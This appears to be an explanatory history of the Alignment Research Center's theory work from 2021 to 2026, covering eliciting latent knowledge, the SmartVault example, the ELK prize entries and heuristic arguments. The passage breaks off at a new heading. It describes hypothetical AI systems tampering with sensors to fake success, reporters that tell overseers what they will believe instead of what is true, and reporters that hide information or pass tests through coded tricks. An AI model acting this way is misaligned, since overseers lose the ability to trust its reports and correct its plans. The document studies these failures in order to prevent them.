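# How the Alignment Research Center's theory research moved from eliciting latent knowledge to heuristic arguments, 2021–2026

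## What ARC was founded to do, 2021

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people running them want. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021 after leading work on aligning language models at OpenAI. Its theory team first studied how to make an AI system report what it knows when no human can check the answer. In 2022 the team turned to a more mathematical project, developing a formal account of arguments that explain a neural network's behavior without proving anything about it. Since 2025 it has tried to work out what a network does on average from the numbers inside it, at least as accurately as by running the network many times.

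Christiano took his doctorate in statistical learning theory at the University of California, Berkeley. He joined OpenAI in 2017, according to TIME, and became one of the principal architects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's responses and the model learns to produce responses that it predicts people will rate highly. He left at the end of January 2021 and published *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* on 26 April. He was then ARC's only member and worked on theory. He thought there was a good chance of big improvements in alignment within a few years, and a good chance that leading laboratories would use them.

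Christiano described the plan in more detail in a public question session, *AMA: Paul Christiano, alignment researcher* (2021). ARC would look for an algorithm, or at least the ideas for one, that laboratories could adopt right away and that would leave them much better prepared for later systems. It would then publish the ideas, talk to people at the laboratories and help implement them. He hoped to hire perhaps two researchers that year. By early 2022, *ARC is hiring!* described the organization's goal as developing alignment strategies that would keep working however far anyone scaled up machine learning, and however the models turned out to work inside.

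### Intent alignment

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano had defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. This is usually called intent alignment, and it concerns the system's motives rather than its competence. A system that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned under this definition, even if H prefers oranges.

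The definition deliberately leaves a lot out, so an aligned system can still misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or even build an unaligned system while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano thought these errors were much less urgent than bad motives and would probably need quite different techniques. He also conceded that the definition was extremely imprecise, because nobody knows exactly what "trying" means for a machine. A system's motive can't simply be inferred from the objective its training rewards. For example, evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but humans don't try to maximize it.

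The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that modern machine learning would produce severe misalignment if people scaled it up to large enough computers and datasets. It acknowledges that practitioners might adapt before any catastrophe, but argues that using theory to work out methods in advance would lower the risk.

### Networks, training and sampling

These systems are neural networks, which turn a list of input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate numbers, which vary with the input, are called activations. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next.

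Training sets the weights automatically. It usually starts from random weights and measures how wrong the outputs are on example data. This error is called the loss. Gradient descent then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves each weight a small step in its direction, and repeats the process many times.

How the finished network behaves "in general" depends on the input distribution, which gives every possible input a probability. The expected value of the output is its average over all inputs, weighted by probability. Nobody can run a large network on every input, so people estimate this average by random sampling, or Monte Carlo estimation. They draw n inputs at random, run the network on each, and take the mean. If single outputs typically differ from the true average by σ, the mean of n outputs typically differs from it by σ/√n. Halving the error therefore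 takes four times as many runs, and one more correct decimal digit takes about a hundred times as many. ARC's recent work aims to outperform this procedure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a typical target, the expected output of an MLP on inputs from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

Gradient descent and random sampling both select networks based only on their outputs. Two networks that give the same answers on the training data have the same loss, even if they compute those answers differently, and they may give different answers on inputs that training didn't cover. Christiano's doubts about training on human approval start from this problem.

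### The worst-case standard

Christiano called a system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists correction. He wanted a training method with no plausible story of how it could produce such a system. The method also had to be competitive, producing a system roughly as cheap to build and as capable as one built the ordinary way, since a safe method that gave up too much ability would lose out to an unsafe one. One plausible story of a method failing either requirement was enough to reject it, even if the failure might never happen in practice.

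The work alternates between two roles, builder and breaker. The builder proposes a method, the breaker describes a conceivable case in which it fails, and the builder tries again. In 2021 Christiano mostly played both roles.

Christiano's first round tested human approval, the basis of RLHF. In his example, an AI system watches the world through cameras and controls some machinery. One model learns to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the system searches for plans that it expects people to rate highly. In the breaker's case, the first model comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some available plans gain influence in ways that are plain from the model's predictions but invisible to a person watching a video. That influence is enough to tamper with the cameras,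 and a faked scene can look much better than any future the system could really bring about, so the search settles on a plan for producing the fake. Christiano thought that something like this was pretty likely eventually but far from certain. Approval alone failed the test because the scenario was plausible.

The builder next proposes giving the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed. Christiano had worked on one version of this, iterated amplification. But the knowledge that matters might come from a search over possible models of the world that is too large to break into steps any assistant could carry out or check. The system could then predict what was happening on a computer outside the cameras' view, and the raters, even with their assistants, would have no way to learn that prediction. Refusing to use such a model would keep people safe but would not be competitive.

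A third proposal, imitative generalization, has training search for a model that people can understand and use to make predictions themselves, rather than any model that predicts the data. Christiano objected by imagining a system that models the world atom by atom. The facts about atoms would already predict everything the cameras record, so an account of how atoms make up people and computers would only make the model more complicated, and the search would leave it out. He found a contradiction in this example, since no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But the difficulty came back when he replaced the atoms with some coarser but still alien description.

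That episode shows how much depends on the word "plausible". In ordinary computer science the worst case is an exact object, such as a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, and anyone can check it. Nobody can specify a story about the whole world that exactly, so deciding whether one is plausible is partly a matter of judgment. Christiano admitted the difference and pointed to the early days of cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. He hoped that alignment would go the same way.

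Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that survived every failure story at 25 to 50 percent. Not finding one could still be useful, because a set of stories that defeated every proposal might combine into an argument that the problem is impossible, or show which extra assumption about the world would make it solvable. Thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, and a researcher can do it for systems that do not exist yet. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a strategy relying on some real regularity in the networks people train may never be seriously considered, because the person looking for failures can always imagine a network without that regularity. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. He wanted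 theoretical and empirical work to go on in parallel.

In the question session he also said that he was starting with "low-stakes" alignment, roughly the case in which no single bad decision does irreversible harm. He left to others the problem of proving that a network will never do something terrible on a rare input, though he thought it badly needed more theory, and ARC later returned to it.

### Honest answers, summer 2021

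In the breaker's cases against both approval and amplification, the system contains information that would expose the bad plan, but the people in charge cannot get it out. If the system answered questions truthfully, they could ask whether anyone had tampered with the cameras. Through mid-2021, Christiano wrote a series of posts about whether a system could be trained to answer truthfully.

*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the obvious approach, which is to train a system both to do some job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can reliably answer themselves. If the system buys a stock because it predicts a merger, it should mention the merger when asked. Training could produce what Christiano called the intended policy, which answers as honestly as the system's knowledge allows, or the instrumental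 policy, which gives whatever answer will score well, for instance by predicting what a human would say. The two policies give the same answers on the training questions but differ on questions that people cannot answer, which are the ones that matter. From his conversations, Christiano gathered that a large share of the optimists among machine-learning researchers expected smart enough models to generalize honestly, while many alignment researchers thought the whole project hopeless. He objected to the second group's method because he wanted to see the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

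He had already tried to repair the naive strategy, and his calculation shows what he feared. He assumed that training favors whichever model takes the fewest bits to describe, and that the system's model of the world takes a trillion bits. An honest answerer needs a further 10,000 bits to translate between that model and ordinary language. An imitator of humans needs only 1,000, because the humans are already in the world model and it just has to look up what they would say. Training would therefore favor the imitator, which is 9,000 bits shorter.

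Christiano's fix was to first specify both answerers, which took 11,000 bits, and half of the world model. The other half, including everything about how humans behave, was then filled in on the condition that the two answerers agree on the training questions. Very few possible humans use language correctly. If only one in 2^10,000 does, the condition determines 10,000 bits that would otherwise have to be specified. The total is (N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000, the same as for the imitator. So at best the fix removed the imitator's advantage, and a second step, with more careful labels for cases in which people make mistakes, was needed to favor honesty. Christiano thought the specifics were fairly unlikely to hold up.

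A collaborator soon tested the proposal in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, with a defender who suggests a way of weighting models and an attacker who looks for a dishonest model that the weighting still favors. The agreement condition was supposed to save bits for the honest answerer, but one attack used it to save bits on facts about the data instead. The defender responded by checking agreement on all possible inputs rather than just the training data, though only where the human in the model ought to understand the question. The attacker then filled in a human who understands nothing. The condition never applies to such a person, so satisfying it takes no bits and the honest answerer loses its expected savings. The write-up calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and judges it basically fatal to the approach.

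Meanwhile Christiano had found a second route to the same failure, one that works even when the system has no other reason to model humans. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* he supposed that a person and an AI system describe the world in different terms. The person thinks in states s, such as a cat being in the room, with a probability P for each and a rule O for what a camera would show. On seeing a video ω, the person works out which states could have produced it and answers a question q accordingly:

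HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

The system has its own states s′, probabilities P′ and camera rule O′. To answer as intended, it would first work out what is going on in its own terms and then translate the result into the person's terms through a map c:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

HumanAnswer doesn't use the map c, which may be very complicated. If training tends to produce simpler reporters, it may well produce HumanAnswer rather than one that uses c. If someone hacks the camera to show a cat in an empty room, the system's own description includes the hack, and c would translate it as a hack. HumanAnswer relies on the video, so it would report a cat.

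Christiano considered several solutions, including one based on how the two maps respond to small changes. A perfectly faked scene is similar to many others in which the tampering is slightly visible. When the scene changes from the perfect fake to one of these, HumanAnswer abruptly switches from "cat" to "something is wrong with the camera", whereas the intended map changes smoothly. A training rule that penalized such jumps might pick out the intended map. He could not make this work because he had no good way to learn what counts as a small change in the system's own terms. He worried less about a related problem, that c might drop things for which people have no concept, such as unfamiliar microscopic machines. He tentatively thought that events people cannot understand do harm only through consequences they can understand.

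This work was all theoretical, but in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* Christiano proposed a test on real models. Researchers would start with a language model that had learned to predict both English and French text. They would train it to answer English questions about the grammar of French sentences and the meanings of their words, then test whether it could accurately answer questions about tone, which they had left out of the training. The model uses tone to predict the next word, so in that sense it has the information. Bilingual speakers could score the answers, which nobody will be able to do for knowledge that no human has. Christiano guessed that training on two categories would not carry over to a third, but that it had a much better chance if people also penalized plainly implausible answers. He did not expect models of the GPT-3 generation to show the instrumental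 policy at all, so good results would have removed the more ordinary reasons for pessimism without resolving his main worry. He knew of nobody who planned to run the experiment.

The mismatch problem was the one that led to ARC's later research. A collaborator spent a week on it with Christiano and published the unfinished result as *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*. According to a note now at the top of that work, *ARC's first technical report*, on eliciting latent knowledge, has made it obsolete.

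## The ELK report and the prize contest, 2021–2022

ARC published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) in December 2021. The report asked how to train a model to report facts that it uses to make predictions but that people cannot see for themselves, a problem it called ELK for short. Mark Xu worked at ARC and Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. The three didn't claim to have discovered the problem, since many researchers had described something similar over the previous ten years. In its announcement, ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's. It thought its main contribution was a more precise account of why this is hard, along with many possible solutions. The report pairs each solution with a case in which it would probably fail.

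### A diamond in a vault

The report's running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't work the machinery, so an AI system does it. Like the system in Christiano's first round, it searches for actions whose predicted videos it expects people to rate highly. The report calls the model that predicts the videos the predictor.

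People can follow a few of these plans, but most are too complicated, so they have to judge by the video. One plan might stop a robber, while another might let the robber leave with the diamond and then feed the camera a picture of it, and the two videos could look identical. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on this because a capable enough system might get around any set of sensors. They also disliked the prospect of people adding sensors forever while their own AI searched for ways to fool them.

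The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict what the camera would show afterwards, so the information the owner needs is somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues proposed adding a component, the reporter, that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer were "no", the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the theft happened.

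### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train the reporter is the naive strategy Christiano had described earlier in 2021. A weak AI system operates the vault and tampers with the camera only in ways that are easy to notice, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match people's answers.

To find a case in which this fails, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which ones depend directly on which and probabilities for each dependence. Given the values of a few variables, such as the actions and the first part of the video, the net gives probabilities for all the others. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault"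 and "in a robber's bag".

In this setting a reporter could work in at least two ways. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and answers with what a person who saw them would believe. Christiano had called these the intended answer and the human answer in his posts the previous summer.

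Suppose the training data includes a video in which a robber clumsily hangs a photograph in front of the camera. The person labeling the video notices and answers that the diamond is gone. The direct translator gives the same answer because the predictor's variables put the diamond in the robber's bag. The human simulator also gives that answer, because it calculates that the person would notice the photograph. Both reporters have zero error on this example and on every other training example, since people chose only cases that they could judge correctly. Gradient descent therefore cannot use the error to choose between them. When the system later considers a plan with a perfect fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. If training has produced the simulator, the search will favor plans that fool people, just as it did before anyone added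 a reporter.

Mistakes in the labels make this worse. If a person wrongly labels one video, the simulator copies the mistake and the translator doesn't, so the simulator fits the labels better. Christiano and colleagues mostly assumed perfect labels, because they saw several promising ways to deal with errors, such as penalizing an answer only if it is clearly worse than some alternative, and because perfect labels would not solve the problem.

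Later work turned part of this argument into a theorem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) considered training that rewards answers an evaluator thinks are right and has no preference among systems that perform equally well. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn, every sufficiently capable system will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that imitates the evaluator. The proof assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't cover the mismatch that concerned ARC most. It also doesn't apply to training methods that choose between equally good systems based on how they work inside.

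Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that real networks are much messier than Bayes nets, but they thought it plausible that a real predictor would do something like this for at least some parts of the world. Under ARC's worst-case standard, that plausibility was enough for the example to count.

### Better training data

The report then follows the builder-breaker method, and the builder first tries to find training data on which the human simulator does badly.

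In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it fails when the system exploits something that no person knows about, such as an obscure physical effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

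The builder then brings back the AI assistants from Christiano's earlier work, now able to run experiments and explain new ideas, so that the operator can learn about the transistors too. Nobody knows whether such assistants would be safe to train, but Christiano and colleagues assumed that they would work perfectly, because they thought the hardest problem, the amount of computation needed, would remain even then. Gradient descent gives the predictor whatever knowledge improves its predictions, and teaching people the same things in a form they can understand may take far more computation. They suggested comparing a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC wanted a method that needed only slightly more computation than ordinary training. If people can't learn everything the predictor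 uses within that limit, a reporter can imitate the best-informed people possible within it and miss whatever they would miss.

Imitative generalization would avoid the slow teaching by searching directly for the best net that people could use. But the best net might have no variables for diamonds or robbers, the problem Christiano had already met with the model made of atoms. Christiano and colleagues compared receiving such a net to being given the program that runs the universe by aliens. Civilization might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out that program, but people who were given it might recognize familiar objects in it after only a few years. The researchers wanted to describe exactly how people would do this for any net they might receive, but could not. They called finding the right match ontology identification, and most of the rest of the report is about it.

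### Penalties on the reporter

No set of labels seemed able to separate the two reporters in the worst case, so Christiano and colleagues looked at how the reporters compute their answers. Training would minimize the reporter's error plus a penalty. Both reporters have the same error on perfect data, so training would favor the one with the lower penalty. The builder needed a penalty that was always lower for the direct translator.

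Complexity is a natural thing to penalize. The human simulator has to contain the person's entire model of the world, while the translator only needs to define each of the person's concepts in the predictor's terms. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The person's model stays the same size, so the simulator does too, but the translator may grow without any obvious limit. If the predictor describes the world in terms of physical fields, a translator that counts the people in a room may have to identify atoms from the fields, then molecules, then solid bodies.

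The report works this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and from these counts they infer objects that move or flicker in characteristic ways. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator must store only how the objects behave, which, according to the report, should grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the simulator would be simpler.

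A penalty on computing time looks better for the translator, because the simulator has to reason through the person's Bayes net to answer a question, while the translator can look up results that the predictor has already calculated. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables and a question depends on many of them, looking them up could take longer than simulating a person. The simulator would have an advantage if its own reasoning problems were easy. Problems that are too hard for any reporter, such as decrypting a message without the key, don't help the translator if the predictor can't solve them either. The builder needs training questions that are hard for the simulator and much easier for the translator. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to guarantee a supply of them, but found this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones and left open whether a clever dataset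 would work.

They also proposed penalizing a reporter for how much of the predictor's calculation it needs, because the predictor calculates what happens in the room before it calculates what the camera will show. Suppose a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen, which rips after he has left. The translator needs only the calculation up to the theft, while the simulator also needs the later calculation of whether the screen will rip and reveal the theft to the person watching.

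The breaker replaces him with a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After that, nobody can yet tell whether he will steal the diamond, but people will certainly believe it is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it establishes either what is true or what people will believe can answer sooner than the translator. Here it would answer that the diamond is safe.

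Another penalty relies on a translator being specific to one predictor. If the predictor's variables change, the translator's answers become nonsense, while a simulator works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. The builder therefore penalizes reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator can avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it finds a different one. To do this it must store a description of the predictor, but that description may be short, since a few physical laws can describe a simulation with an enormous number of atoms.

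The last penalty applies to strange patterns in answers across many cases. Suppose some feature of the action plans, X, helps to corrupt the camera, and people can notice X but don't know what it does. When X is present, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the system really defends the diamond, so the diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. People would expect it to look safe in only 2%, with tampering and a real defense equally likely to be the cause. The human simulator reasons as they would and divides the safe-looking videos evenly, reporting tampering in 25% of all cases and a safe diamond in 25%. If the two were unrelated, both would occur in about 6% of cases. The simulator reports both in only 0.5%, because a person who has one explanation for the video doesn't need the other. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases,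 a safe diamond in 1%, and both in 0.5%, as expected if the two are unrelated. People could penalize the simulator's odd pattern without learning what X does.

A dishonest reporter might predict which patterns people would look for and adjust its answers to avoid them. To do this, it would have to identify where people's beliefs are wrong, which seems to require running the whole predictor on many inputs. But a model only twice the size of the person's might reveal the same errors, and running it would take almost no computation compared with running a predictor 10^12 times the size. Christiano and colleagues considered this argument far from conclusive and thought that some consistency check could still give the translator a large advantage.

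### The ideas that ARC had not ruled out

The approaches ARC found most promising combine several of these parts. One adds imitative generalization to the penalties on computing time and inconsistency. Under these penalties, even a bad reporter might have to do some direct translation, along with shortcuts that sometimes give wrong answers. People could then learn the translation and the shortcuts as separate pieces and use only the translation. This requires better penalties than those in the report, and ARC put the chance of finding them below 50%.

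The other approach builds on Christiano's earlier attempt to save bits by requiring answers to agree. The reporter could specify that diamonds are rare and hard, sparkle, and come from the earth's mantle, instead of specifying exactly which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. The training process would then look for something in the predictor that fits. A few such facts might be enough to identify diamonds, and people's other beliefs about them would follow, so the translator could be shorter than a human simulator that has to store all of those beliefs. The difficulty is telling the training process where to look, because the search will probably find the human simulator again unless the instructions exclude it.

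Christiano and colleagues also suggested comparing why the two reporters give consistent answers, though they expected this to raise old philosophical problems. ARC later returned to the reasons behind a model's outputs in its work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag when a model gives its usual output for an unusual internal reason.

The authors were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either solving the problem or clearly understanding why it is hard. Christiano was more cautious, giving perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture of the problem. The authors had at first thought the hard part would be finding any penalty that favored the direct translator. By the time they published, several of their ideas could handle the simplest version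 of the problem, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle.

### Limits and objections

ARC asked for honest answers only in clear cases. A counterexample had to be a case where the model understood the question, the answer was clearly wrong, and the model knew better. ARC had no formal definition of knowing, so it looked for informal signs, such as a feature of the model's calculation that reliably tracks the fact in question and improves the model's predictions. It expected to argue about borderline cases only after someone had found a method that handled the clear ones.

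They used a man named Bob to explain which cases are clear. If tiny machines in Bob's brain influence his choice of a random number, a reporter may attribute the choice to chance, because people have no better explanation. But suppose the machines have replaced the part of his brain that remembers facts, and he says that the capital of France is Paris. A reporter that says he learned this in school is clearly wrong.

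Christiano and colleagues called this the narrow version of ELK and thought there was a good chance it would be enough, because people can work out what they want later if AI systems keep them safe and leave their options open. They sketched a scheme in which a person chooses someone to trust with the decision, usually a near-future version of herself. That person then chooses someone else in the same way, and so on until the choice reaches someone wise enough to judge the AI system's plans. Narrow answers wouldn't expose a cleverly chosen advertisement that slowly changed what someone valued. To catch such manipulation, Christiano and colleagues tentatively proposed comparing the conclusions a person would reach in many futures that looked equally good to her beforehand, since only a few of these would contain the advertisement.

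The solution also had to be competitive in running time, training cost and ability. ARC set aside predictors that contain learning or planning processes of their own. It could not tell whether ontology identification made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty.

Readers questioned these limits in the forum discussion under the Alignment Research Center's announcement. One asked whether ARC wanted correct answers only about situations that people could understand but not see, or also about those beyond human understanding. Cotra replied that a robber might use technology that nobody could explain to the owner within the training budget, but the owner would still understand that the diamond was gone. Xu added that ARC wanted correct answers about diamonds however strange the world became, because the world might change faster than people's understanding of it.

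Charlie Steiner objected that an idea like "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world. He argued that if researchers assume people's judgments are sound until something goes wrong, an AI system under pressure to get good ratings may find exactly the cases in which they aren't. Ramana Kumar questioned whether it could be clear that the diamond was there yet unclear whether anyone could detect it, since people can act to find out, for example by first disabling whatever is interfering with their view. ARC replied that it had no precise definition of an unambiguous question, but that one can describe simple imaginary worlds in which the diamond has clearly gone and nothing people do will reveal that. This answer is good enough for the report's counterexamples, in which the reporter is plainly wrong, but not for a proposed solution, because anyone claiming to have solved ELK would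 have to say which questions the solution covers. Friedl and colleagues raised a similar doubt in 2026, when they asked what an honest answer would be if the question concerned something with no counterpart in the system's model of the world.

Another commenter proposed matching the predictor's states to the person's. Two states would count as close if they led to similar predicted observations whatever actions someone took next, and the system would raise a warning about any state far from everything in the person's model. ARC objected that someone could disconnect the camera and controls from the vault and connect them to a machine that simulates the world as people expect it to be. This state would match a safe vault perfectly. The commenter replied that a model in this state no longer has any knowledge of the difference to report, and that the system would be unlikely to find the narrow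 path to it. ARC answered that the model had planned the tampering, so it had the knowledge before the switch. ARC also expected such tampering to become more attractive over time, because faking success stays about equally hard while real tasks get harder.

### The contest

In early 2022, ARC invited other people to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training method that survived all of ARC's published counterexamples. A method earned at least $5,000 if the breaker had to make a new assumption about the world to defeat it, even if the method didn't solve ELK. The largest prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or could be broken only by a new idea from ARC. The deadline was 15 February. ARC also gave $11,000 for proposals made before the contest, including $5,000 to David Dalrymple and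 $3,000 to Kumar.

Entrants had to assume several worst cases at once. The predictor could be far larger than the person's model and still have a shorter description. Simulating a person could take little computation. Some tampering could be impossible to detect afterwards and look nothing like the tampering people can catch. ARC told entrants that better training data alone would probably not be enough, and that a solution would probably need a penalty based on the model's internal structure.

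The first round covered 30 proposals from 25 people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that $70,000 went to eight people, but its list names only seven. Sam Marks received the largest award, $20,000. Jacob Hilton, who later joined ARC, won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

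ARC received 197 proposals by the end of the contest. Its *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800, and none came close to the $50,000 maximum. ARC warned that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls and had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

### The entries and their counterexamples

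Honorable mentions went mostly to ideas that ARC could defeat with small changes to its existing counterexamples. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary, since the direct translator distinguishes a safe diamond from a perfect fake and the human simulator doesn't. But a simulator can vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state to choose randomly among the possibilities a person would consider. Others proposed penalizing a reporter if it was useful for predicting human behavior, but a simulator could avoid the penalty by scrambling its calculations so that no other model could use them.

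The most popular winning idea, used in sixteen of the entries on ARC's list of winners, was to reward reporters whose answers help another AI system, for example by letting it guess the predictor's internal state. Karnofsky, Carl Shulman, Mary Phuong, and Victoria Krakovna with two colleagues were among those who submitted these entries. The simplest versions fail because a reporter can pass on hidden information through its choice of words. Better versions allowed only short answers and required them to be consistent with each other. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide information in its answers to questions that the video can't resolve, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Entrants could exclude irrelevant questions like that one, but whenever tampering is possible, some relevant facts can't be determined from the video either, including whether anyone has tampered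 with the camera. ARC gave these entries prizes because its counterexample needed the extra assumption that the reporter could hide the information easily.

Marks proposed penalizing reporters whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly, an idea Christiano had tried in 2021. The simulator's answers jump in this way once a fake becomes good enough to fool people. Christiano had not found a way to define a small change in the predictor's own terms, and ARC's counterexample came from the same difficulty. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes the predictor only slightly but greatly changes what it describes, so the translator's answers will jump too.

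Hilton, Karnofsky and four others proposed limiting how much of the predictor the reporter may use. If the reporter chooses which parts to read, the careful robber is again a counterexample, because it can take less information to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true. If the designer chooses the parts in advance, they may lack what the translator needs, since the predictor may store the same fact in different places at different times. Choosing them at random doesn't help if the simulator needs much less information than the translator, because almost any selection large enough for the translator will also be large enough for the simulator.

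Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant known only as P, suggested first compressing the predictor's state, keeping enough information to answer questions but too little to work out what people will see. However, the best compression might itself work by simulating a person, which would let it discard everything that people don't understand. ARC was unsure whether anyone could compute such a compression in practice, but thought the proposal made the dishonest reporter's job harder.

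Abram Demski proposed testing the reporter by experiment. Someone makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes one of the reporter's answers, runs the rest of the predictor's calculation, and asks a person whether the new answers make sense together. ARC described a reporter that would pass this test by simulating a person. It checks one particular part of the predictor. When that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. When someone has changed it, the reporter treats the change as a coded instruction to pretend that some fact is different, and simulates a person who believes the altered fact. The reporter would pass because changing that part is the smallest available change, and so the one the experimenter would make.

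Three more winning entries, including one from Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, proposed training a series of reporters on gradually more powerful predictors. Honest translation may be the simplest method for a weak predictor, and each update might be too small to make a switch to simulation worthwhile. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers are optimistic for similar reasons. But a predictor might start modeling the world in an entirely new way. Even if it gives the new method little weight at first, the reporter needs a new translator for it, and adding a simulator could be easier.

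Another prizewinning idea ARC discussed has the predictor hand part of its work to an AI system that reasons the way people do. The predictor would seem to need to describe the world honestly to get useful help. But it could instead describe a made-up world containing a computer that is running whatever calculation it needs, and let the other system work out the result.

### After the contest

The number and quality of the entries surprised the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and it had underestimated how much the proposals would resemble one another. ARC's counterexamples were also alike, since most assume that simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, which leaves a dishonest reporter enough spare capacity to satisfy whatever extra test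 the builder adds. ELK therefore remained unsolved after the contest, and there was some reason to think that more proposals of the same type would fail in the same way. The contest did introduce people to ARC's methods, one of its stated purposes. One contestant later wrote that most of the report's value had come from seeing the builder-breaker method in action.

There is little evidence about what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did in the spring and summer of 2022. Its list of posts has nothing between the contest results and a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, the practice of treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC described formalizing this practice as an open problem that was now central to its approach to ELK.

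## Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence, November 2022

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training for different reasons. To tell them apart, ARC wanted explanations of a network's outputs that a computer could check. Mathematical proofs are one such kind of explanation. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) explained why they doubted that proofs would work for neural networks and proposed a weaker kind of argument.

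### Why proof asks too much

Suppose a complicated function f turns every whole number into 0 or 1, with no visible pattern and no bias towards either. It is almost certainly true that, for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N outputs are 1s, since about half of them should be. But a proof has to rule out every possible coincidence, and it can do that only by using some special structure in f. If f has no such structure, nobody can prove the claim.

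Christiano and his co-authors suspected that most true statements are like this. They thought mathematicians seldom notice because mathematicians work mainly in areas with enough structure to make proofs possible. They doubted there was reason to expect formal proofs even for very simple properties of very small networks.

People still reason well about such questions. In one of the paper's examples, someone puts 15 balls at random on the left half of a frictionless pool table, starts each one moving at a meter per second in a random direction, and wants to know the chance that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds. Describing the table at any moment takes 60 numbers, so following every possible arrangement is infeasible. But if the balls are treated as independent, a single distribution over one ball's position and velocity is enough. The positions quickly spread out evenly, so each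 ball has almost exactly a 50% chance of being on the left, and the chance that most of them are on the left is also almost exactly 50%.

This answer could be wrong. If all the balls start out moving almost straight up and down, at different positions across the table, they never collide and never leave the left half. Over long periods this unlikely case accounts for most of the remaining bias towards the left, and the calculation leaves it out. A proof that the estimate is accurate would have to deal with every exception of this kind.

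Another option is interpretability research, which usually aims to help people understand what a network is doing. Christiano, Neyman and Xu were unsure whether every network works in a way that people can understand. They wanted arguments that could be uncertain, like human explanations, but that a machine could check, like a proof.

### Twin primes near one million

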